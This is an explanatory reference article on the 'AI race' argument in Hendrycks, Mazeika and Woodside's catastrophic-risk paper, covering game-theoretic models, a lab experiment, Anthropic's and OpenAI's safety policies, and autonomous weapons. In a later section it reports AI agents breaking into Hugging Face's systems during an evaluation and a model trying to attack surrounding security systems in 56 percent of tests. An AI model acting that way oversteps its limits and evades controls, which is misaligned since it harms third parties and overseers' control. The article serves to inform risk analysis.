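# The "AI Race" Argument in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks": Competition, Safety and Control

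## The paper's argument and the game behind it

An AI race is competition that drives states and companies to build and deploy artificial intelligence (AI) faster than is safe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats it as one of four main sources of catastrophe from AI. The three wrote the paper at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and released it in June 2023, with a final version that October. They usually write for researchers who run experiments on AI systems, but this paper is for the general public. It includes short fictional stories and uses what they call "a simplified style", so the argument about the AI race relies on historical cases and has no equations.

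Each of the four sources of risk has a different kind of cause. Malicious use, in which people set out to do harm with AI, is intentional. Organizational risks, such as a leak from a careless laboratory, are accidental. Rogue AIs, systems that escape human control, are an internal cause because the danger lies in the technology. The AI race is an "environmental/structural" cause. Its danger comes from competitive pressure, so it can arise even if nobody wants harm or makes a mistake. A well-meaning person who took over one of the companies would face the same pressure as the previous chief executive.

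The paper's four categories of risk overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues treat accidents separately from the race because, in their account, competitive pressure was low when the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters happened in 1986. But they also describe a company that saves money on information security during a race and lets one of its systems leak to someone malicious. Their strongest claim is that if states and companies do not work together to end AI races, that failure "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", one from which humanity could not recover. They present this as their view and attach no probability to it. If a race also makes leaks, misuse and loss of control more likely, its rank among the four risks depends partly on whether one attributes those disasters to the race.

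### The collective action problem

The claim rests on the idea of a collective action problem, in which choices that are rational for each party leave all of them worse off. A familiar case is companies and individuals putting their own profit and convenience above the effects of their emissions. The paper's main example is the Cold War. Neither superpower wanted to live under the threat of nuclear war, but each saw the other's arsenal as a danger to its survival and built more weapons in response. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even.

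Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to defend itself, its neighbours see this as a threat, and they arm too. They also quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who warned in 2018 that the American security establishment would at times "lose control of what it creates". Danzig observed that deterrence reduces attacks but does nothing about accidents. A country can therefore lead an arms race and still be less safe than before the race began.

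"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" then illustrates the choice with hypothetical numbers. In its example, military leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, with extinction as a possible result, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The paper argues that rational leaders may accept the 10 percent risk because people fighting a war often regard it as a struggle for existence.

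If extinction and defeat are the only harmful outcomes, that comparison favours racing whenever extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10). But the comparison omits a good deal. The opponent may also be racing, which creates a risk of extinction whatever the leader does, and a leader who races can still lose.

### A worked two-player case

The following example, which is this reference's own, fills in the missing outcomes. Defeat counts as a harm of 1 and extinction as a harm of E. Each side that races adds an independent 10 percent chance of extinction, so the chance is 19 percent if both race. If extinction does not occur, a side that refrains while the other races has a 99 percent chance of defeat. When both sides make the same choice, they are evenly matched and each has a 50 percent chance of defeat.

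| One side | Its rival | Expected cost to that side | E = 3 | E = 5 | E = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Races | Refrains | 0.1E + 0.009 | 0.309 | 0.509 | 1.009 |
| Refrains | Races | 0.1E + 0.891 | 1.191 | 1.391 | 1.891 |
| Races | Races | 0.19E + 0.405 | 0.975 | 1.355 | 2.305 |

Racing has the lower expected loss when E is below 4.91 if the rival refrains, and when E is below 5.4 if the rival races. Both limits are far below 9.9 because racing improves a side's odds by less than the simple comparison implies. It moves a side from even odds to near-certain victory if the rival refrains, and from near-certain defeat to even odds if the rival races.

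When E is below 4.91, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race (provided extinction is at least half as bad as defeat). Between 4.91 and 5.4 they face an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. Above 5.4 each does better to refrain, whatever the other does. For leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation, E is not far above 1, well within the range of the prisoner's dilemma.

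Since nobody gains from a destructive arms race, Hendrycks and colleagues write, "all actors would be rational to take steps to cooperate". In the prisoner's dilemma, this is true of only some steps. Both sides gain from an agreement that inspectors can enforce, which at E = 3 cuts each side's loss from 0.975 to 0.5, but neither gains by keeping a promise that the other can break undetected. In the assurance game, a credible promise is enough. When E is above 5.4, no agreement is necessary, because a side that understands its own interest will stop even if the other doesn't. So for the conclusion to follow, there must also be some means of enforcement, or leaders must fear extinction much more than defeat.

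The limits also depend on the leaders' estimate of the risk. If each racing side adds only a 1 percent chance of extinction, the limits rise to about 49.0 and 49.5. Two governments that dread extinction equally can therefore face different games because they disagree about how likely it is. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of two competing firms gives a similar result, with perpetual racing sustained at low risk and ruled out at high risk.

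The result also depends on the two sides' risks being independent. Suppose instead that their systems share the same flaw, so that the total risk is 10 percent whether one side races or both do. A side whose rival is racing then cannot reduce the risk by stopping, so racing is its better reply however large E is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with a similar outcome, in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". With a shared flaw, restraint is still the better reply to restraint once E exceeds 4.91. Above that value the game is an assurance game however large E is, and each side's better choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back.

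### How much safety competitors give up

Developers usually have to decide how much care to take, not just whether to race. Section 3 of the paper has no formal model of that decision. It describes a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety standards because each fears being undercut by the others, but it doesn't use that phrase. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page paper for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had set out a formal model ten years earlier.

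In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. With probability s the winner's AI works, and with probability 1 − s there is a disaster for everybody.

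A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the inverse of the ratio in the worked case, so if extinction is five times as bad as defeat, e is 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The solution is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the most capable team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must drop its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of no more than s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Staying behind is better as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at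 Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap is larger than e. A leader with a close rival therefore takes fewer precautions than one with a large lead.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. The most capable team wins in all three situations. The teams give up safety without changing the order in which they finish. This is very close to how Hendrycks and colleagues describe arms races, in which every party advances and none gains much.

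The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A higher μ lowers the risk, because talent and resources then decide the race and teams gain little by cutting corners. When μ is near 0, the teams take no precautions.

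Two of these patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. When μ and enmity are both low, full information can be safer than private information. For two teams at μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 percent with full information and 56 percent with private information.

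The result on information is the hardest to apply to real competitors. The teams in the game choose once and cannot bargain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms choose how fast to advance, hidden capabilities make a restrained pace harder to sustain. Secrecy may slow a rival who would otherwise rush, but it also hides whether that rival is keeping an agreement.

Enmity is easier to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If two teams with an enmity of 1 promise half the prize to causes that both value fully, their effective enmity falls to 0.5, and with full information the risk drops from 42 to 23 percent. All of this depends on the model's assumption that more safety means less speed.

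### An experiment with paid participants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested whether people behave like the players in such models. It builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and other colleagues, in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback.

Each participant played a company and competed against one rival online. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and the companies split it if they tied. A company that won or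 tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people. After dropouts, timeouts and failed comprehension tests, they analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

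Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. People did not play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict their play. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

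The rival's last move was a better predictor. In an exploratory analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. The association is weaker in the preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own baseline. In that regression, for a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds are about a third higher after a rival's Unsafe choice, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

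The evidence for the finding in the title is even weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often when both sides had just played Safe, but the effect is significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

A laboratory game can show how people respond to incentives set by an experimenter, but not that AI companies or governments face those incentives. Every participant in this experiment had a rival, so there is no comparison with people who develop a technology alone. The setback also affected only companies that won or tied. The leader in the 10 and 99 percent example, by contrast, risks everyone's survival, and the experiment did not test whether people will do that.

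The payoffs also made a little risk very attractive. In a nine-round game with a 90 percent maximum, a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. It carries a 10 percent chance of a setback and an expected return of about 99 units, against 59 for a tie between two Safe players. This may partly explain why raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent changed so little. The experiment modestly supports the idea that unsafe conduct spreads from one rival to another, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the larger claim.

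### Is it a race at all?

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, rejects the comparison with an arms race. Her essay "AI Is Not an Arms Race" appeared in Time on 31 May 2023, shortly before the first version of the paper. Grace argues that in a classic arms race, one party could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be a losing move even for someone purely selfish. Whether it is depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how much one party's caution protects the others, how bad it is to come second, how much danger each extra racer adds and how the others respond.

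Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. In their discussion of natural selection among AI systems, they also conclude that the AIs would win an AI race. But they think racing can be rational for each competitor even when the result is ruinous for all of them, while Grace doubts that it is rational even for the individual competitor.

Either position can be right in the worked case, depending on the value of E. When E is above 5.4, Grace is right, and a selfish player should stop whatever the rival does. When E is below 4.91, racing is still the best selfish move, although both sides end up worse off. Most of the conditions Grace lists are quantities in this case, so the objection shows that the prisoner's dilemma is an assumption that needs evidence, but not that the assumption is false.

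Grace's own analogy is a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. The worked case shows how much this reasoning can change the result. If a leader believes that racing at home adds a 2 percent chance of extinction while the rival's racing adds 10, the limits rise from about 5 to about 25, and the leader should race unless extinction is about 25 times as bad as defeat. If both leaders believe this of themselves and both are wrong, they race at a true risk of 19 percent.

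Grace (2026) returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, which compares the AI race to several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates. Each city is trying to get its horse inside before its enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The cities are clearly racing, but racing may still be a mistake. Likewise, a chief executive's announcement of a race is evidence that companies are racing, but much weaker evidence that racing is in their interest.

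Grace's last condition, how others respond, may matter most. The table treats the rival's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) presupposes a prisoner's dilemma and overlooks how racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If a rival copies what a country does, the only possible outcomes are mutual restraint, with a loss of 0.5, and mutual racing, with a loss of 0.19E + 0.405. Restraint is then better for any E above 0.5, so a country doesn't need a special dread of extinction to prefer it.

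How far this applies to the United States and China depends on what China would do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urges the United States not to provoke it. If this is right, China might still respond to American restraint with restraint of its own. An American government that thinks China will race regardless has to use the fixed-rival comparison, in which stopping is the better choice only above 5.4.

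## How competition leads companies to cut corners on safety

Testing an AI system thoroughly takes time, and a rival can use that time to release its own product. The careful company can then relax its standards to catch up, or keep them and lose influence to a less careful rival. Either way, customers end up using less safe systems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that even companies that want to take more care are "likely to be swept along".

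"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives two reasons why companies would accept the danger. The people who profit most from a product may disregard the harm it does to others, and intense competition favours short-term gains over long-term outcomes. A company that had to pay for all the damage it caused, and that planned decades ahead, would gain much less from rushing.

### Microsoft in early 2023

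The paper's evidence on AI companies is about Microsoft. In February 2023, the company launched an AI chatbot in its Bing search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Within weeks, the chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

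Microsoft's leaders clearly believed they were in a race and that speed mattered. But neither the speech nor the email shows which tests Microsoft skipped, or whether it would have run them without a rival. Microsoft was also far behind Google in search and had little to lose from an embarrassing launch. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams likewise take greater risks when each team knows only its own capability.

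Schillace's reasoning makes sense for faults that a company can repair after release, which probably include a chatbot's threats. It fails when the damage is irreversible, and a company in a hurry may not know in advance which kind of fault its product has.

### The Pinto, the 737 Max and Bhopal

Hendrycks and colleagues take their examples of fatal corner-cutting from older industries. During the 1960s, imported cars took a growing share of the American market, and Ford responded with a plan to design and build a new model in only 25 months. The Ford Pinto reached customers ahead of schedule, but its fuel tank was near the rear bumper and could explode in a rear collision. The fires killed and injured people, and a jury later held Ford liable.

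According to the first version of the paper, Ford calculated that a repair would cost $11 per car and decided that this was too expensive. The last version omits the figure and emphasises the development schedule.

The change brings the paper closer to later research on the case. In a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case", the legal scholar Gary Schwartz traced the $11 to an analysis that Ford had sent to the federal safety regulator. The analysis covered fuel leaks in rollovers across the whole American industry, not rear collisions in the Pinto. Schwartz did not clear Ford, which had passed over other inexpensive improvements to the fuel system. The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued in 1999 that nobody at Ford had made a single decision to trade lives for money, and that engineers accepted the design because it was normal for small cars at the time.

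Competition from imports explains why Ford hurried the Pinto and wanted to keep it cheap. Weak regulation explains the fires at least as well, because the United States had no federal standard for fuel leaks in rear collisions when the car went on sale. A standard that applied to every manufacturer would have removed the advantage of a cheaper design.

Rivalry played a more direct role in the failures of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing wanted to bring a more fuel-efficient aircraft to market quickly to compete with Airbus. It added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, that could push the aircraft's nose down, and did too little testing and pilot training. Two crashes within months of each other killed 346 people.

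A US House committee investigated the crashes and, in 2020, named the pressure to compete with Airbus as one cause. It also blamed Boeing for making mistaken assumptions about the design and concealing information, and the regulator for delegating much of its oversight to Boeing employees. Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to hurry, but better management or an independent check could have caught the flaw.

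Bhopal is the weakest of the three cases. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in the Indian city, killing thousands of people and injuring up to half a million more. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, which had neglected maintenance and staff training to save money as profits fell. Hendrycks and colleagues write that people often consider this a consequence of competitive pressure. But nobody at Bhopal was hurrying to release a product before a competitor, and falling profits give a company the same reason to cut costs whether they result from a rival, low demand or bad management.

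The paper's counterexamples are the loss of the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Chernobyl is a good one because a Soviet state power station had no commercial rival. Challenger is less clear, because the presidential commission that investigated it found that NASA had been under heavy pressure to fly more often. A demanding schedule can encourage the same shortcuts as competition.

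These two disasters show that ending the AI race would not eliminate accidents. They are compatible with the claim that racing makes accidents more likely, but so few cases, all of them disasters, cannot establish it. Testing it would require comparing accident rates in more and less competitive industries. Commercial aviation is fiercely competitive and also very safe, which suggests that outside supervision can matter more than the amount of competition.

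### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

AI companies provide a more direct test because some explain in writing how rivals affect their safety decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards the company would apply as its models grew more capable, and committed it to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

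Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relaxes that promise in response to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the one that had paused could no longer contribute much to safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

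The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ widely for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a group backed by a leading state could not use the system, or a stolen copy, to make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but does not guarantee that the result will be safe enough.

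Anthropic also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It may justify going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must both approve the report.

An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' conduct would change what Anthropic does:

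| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Would it delay its own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
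| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The commitment to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, but it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. A single careless one releases Anthropic from its promise to delay. The commitment for a company in the lead resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader with a large advantage takes more precautions. Neither commitment requires a delay in a close race with one careless rival, where the pressure should be greatest according to the paper.

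*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the older promise already had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to cases where another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did less. Under version 3.0, it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

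Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, and the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer honesty about these constraints to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic still largely judges itself.

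The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), also welcomes the honesty but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. The old exception applied only if another developer had reached the danger threshold or was about to, so Anthropic would add little risk by following. Under the new policy, Anthropic may be the first to reach it. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka nevertheless considers the old policy unworkable. Sam Bowman of Anthropic responds that the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can verify more of what it does.

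This episode is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues predicted. Anthropic wanted to be careful, but it weakened a promise and gave competition as the reason. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet happened, so the expectation of being undercut was enough to make it weaken the promise.

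Competition may not fully explain the revision, though. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led it, also maintains that the most demanding security standards are not currently achievable. A company can blame rivals for a change it wants for other reasons. Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards while keeping the safeguards it already had, so the change is evidence that its standards are under pressure, but not that its product is less safe.

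### OpenAI's exception and its pause

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had made a similar allowance for its rivals' conduct ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the second version, dated 15 April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

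OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but safeguards only slightly more protective than a reckless competitor's could still be very weak. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

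OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 suggests that competition doesn't always lead companies to cut corners on safety. In July, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had paused some of its training. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone required about 20 percent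 as much computing power as the monitored models used.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported another pause in September.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time of the August pause. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and that OpenAI's investors were disappointed. A simple version of the race argument implies that a company in this position would speed up.

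But the pause was short, and it came after a real break-in. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said at a briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that it was urgent to prepare for similar development "happening outside of OpenAI". Some online commenters quoted by Liu suspected marketing, or wondered whether companies would use safety to explain disappointing training runs. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is pausing for safety or for one of these other reasons. The pause shows that a leading company can stop some work for a few weeks, which is a much smaller step than stopping for a year while its rivals continue.

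### When safety pays

Liability gives a company a reason to spend on prevention, because it makes the company pay for harm that its victims would otherwise bear. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. This reduces the expected loss by $500 million, so a company that must pay for the whole accident saves money by taking the precaution. But if the company has only $10 billion to lose, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $100 million, and it does better financially to take the risk. Liability could not be enforced at all after an accident that killed everyone.

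Liability and damage to reputation also come after the harm is done. The verdict against Ford came after people had already died. Regulators grounded the 737 Max around the world in March 2019, at enormous cost to Boeing, but the prospect of that loss had not led the company to find the flaw in time. Penalties work best when managers foresee the danger and expect to be held responsible for it.

Customers are another source of pressure. A business that lets an AI agent use its files and accounts has good reason to want one that obeys restrictions, even though Ford's president was fond of saying that "Safety doesn't sell". OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving the task they had been given. Without the safeguards used in its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. This kind of improvement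 protects outsiders and also makes the product more reliable for customers.

Safeguards against misuse are harder to sell. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the additional checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Users bear that inconvenience, while the checks mainly benefit potential victims of an attack, who may not be customers. Competition is therefore more likely to reward obedience and reliability than protection against rare disasters that mostly harm people other than the users.

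Companies can also copy each other's precautions. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first. Anthropic's higher revenue in 2026 suggests that a reputation for caution need not ruin a company, although it does not show that customers chose Anthropic for its caution.

Companies still have very strong financial reasons to move fast. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Leading developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. Mills also mentions civil and criminal liability as a possible check, but the critics in the article expect the incentives for speed to outweigh the push for safety.

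### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. Experts rated the severity and probability only of risks within their expertise.

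The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous capabilities and with cyberattacks and weapons at the top of the list. They put the chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for cyberattacks and weapons. With practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimate for competition fell to 7 percent, one of the largest reductions in the study.

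The experts also judged AI developers to be moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the risks, because of liability, damage to their reputations and action by regulators. They considered users and the general public even more vulnerable. This supports the view that developers have some reason to be careful, but less than they would have if they bore all the harm.

The 16.6 percent is an average of expert opinion, and it covers much more than extinction, since the threshold for catastrophe was, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The experts were given a description of competitive dynamics that already included the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so their ratings are not independent evidence for that link. Still, their answers show that many specialists take the danger seriously and think ordinary precautions could more than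 halve it.

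## Handing war and work to AI systems

Even if an AI system passes every safety test, people can end up with less control if competition pressures them to hand it more and more decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loop in both war and business in which AI speeds up events until people can no longer keep pace, people delegate more decisions to AI, and events speed up again. In the paper's fictional story about automated warfare, military leaders insist for years on keeping a "human in the loop", but gradually give this up because they do not trust their adversaries to keep one.

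The loop depends on delay being harmful. A trading firm that reacts a second late loses money, but a government that takes a week to choose a truck supplier loses very little, however fast its rivals' computers are.

### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can identify, target and kill without human intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2020 contest, in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, as a sign of what these weapons may become. They argue that such weapons make war more likely, because leaders can attack without risking their own soldiers' lives, and public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise. Remotely piloted drones have the same advantage, but they need human operators and a radio link that an enemy can jam. With autonomous weapons, commanders may also escape responsibility for war crimes by blaming a faulty system.

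Having fewer soldiers at risk can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Autonomous weapons could make small attacks more common but also easier to leave unanswered. The paper's evidence about casualties and public opinion concerns only the first effect.

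According to Hendrycks and colleagues, fully autonomous drones were probably first used in battle in Libya in March 2020, against retreating forces. Their evidence comes from the final report that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya sent to the Security Council on 8 March 2021. The key passage, which appears in the Red Cross casebook entry *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, attributes the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish drone. Because of the "or", it's possible that people were flying the drones by remote control. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but this describes their programming, not what any drone did in the attacks.

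The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, calls the episode a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that the systems had killed anyone. The manufacturer rejected the claim, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had its own reasons to do so, but the case remains unconfirmed, so the paper's statement that the drone operated "without human oversight" is too strong.

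In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over such weapons. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons without human involvement, but would not let a supplier dictate its decisions. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement preserved human responsibility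 for the use of force.

One company refused and a rival was ready to take its place, as the paper predicts will happen under competition. But if its agreement has the limits Altman described, OpenAI did not have to abandon the principle to win the business. The dispute was also about who should set the limits, and it is not evidence that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon.

### From a false alarm to a flash war

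AI could make cyberattacks faster, more numerous and harder to trace. In 2015, Russian military hackers broke into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attacks on this scale are rare because they draw "a full military response", and that attackers who can hide have less reason to fear one. A victim might also retaliate against the wrong country and widen the conflict.

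The first part of this argument overstates how strongly states respond, since the Ukrainian blackout did not start a wider war. Investigators can also use motive, intercepted messages and human informants to identify an attacker who leaves few technical traces. But this work takes time that automatic retaliation would not allow.

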